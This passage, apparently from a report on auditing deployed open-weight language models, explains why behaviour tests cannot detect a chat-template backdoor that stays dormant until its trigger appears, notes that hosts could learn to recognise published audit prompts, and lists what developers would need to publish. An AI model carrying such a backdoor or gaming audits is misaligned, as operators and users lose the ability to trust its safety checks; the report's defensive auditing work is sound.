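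These calculations treat each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. Sending 100 prompts five times each provides less evidence than sending 500 different prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to be similar.

The operator also has to use the same judge for both copies and include harmless requests to measure false refusals.

### Why behaviour tests can't replace reading the template

A template backdoor can pass all of these tests, because it leaves the prompt unchanged until its trigger appears. If the trigger is absent, Model Equality Testing, API-TAIL and DiFR would compare replies that the same weights produced from the same prompts.

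In the laboratory tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the scores with the clean and altered templates differed by one question in 500 when the trigger was absent. The formula used for refusal rates gives a z of about 0.2 for this difference, which is too small to tell the two copies apart. An operator who compared the two templates would have seen the added lines without asking the model any questions.

Reading the template can't show whether someone has fine-tuned the weights to remove refusals, whether an engine calculates probabilities incorrectly or whether a host has left out a filter. The operator needs to test the replies to find these faults.

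### What developers would have to publish

Operators can do these checks properly only if they have something to compare their copy with. For each release, a developer would need to publish:

- a signed list of hashes that covers the weights, templates and settings files, including those in any official quantized versions;
- test conversations with the exact token numbers they should produce;
- the system prompt, sampling values, engine version and filters behind each safety score;
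- refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, with enough detail about the prompts and the judge for others to repeat the test.

Reference replies to ordinary prompts would also help customers who can't run a very large model themselves to check a hosted copy. Gao and colleagues released a million completions from five models for this kind of research. But a dishonest host could learn to recognize published prompts, so auditors should keep some of their own prompts private.

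Technical standards currently leave most of this to the publisher. OpenSSF's format lets publishers sign a template but doesn't require them to. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined requires a converter to tie a quantized file to the calibration data used to make it. Sharif's draft describes a chain of cryptographic records from training data to individual replies, but it is one person's proposal and has not been adopted as a standard.

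The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them. Many open-weight models are exempt because they have a free and open-source licence and do not pose what the Act calls systemic risk. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the Act also provides that deployers should follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system. It does not specifically require anyone to publish a template's hash or test conversations. Operators can ask for these in their contract if they pay a host, or favour publishers who already provide them if they download free files.
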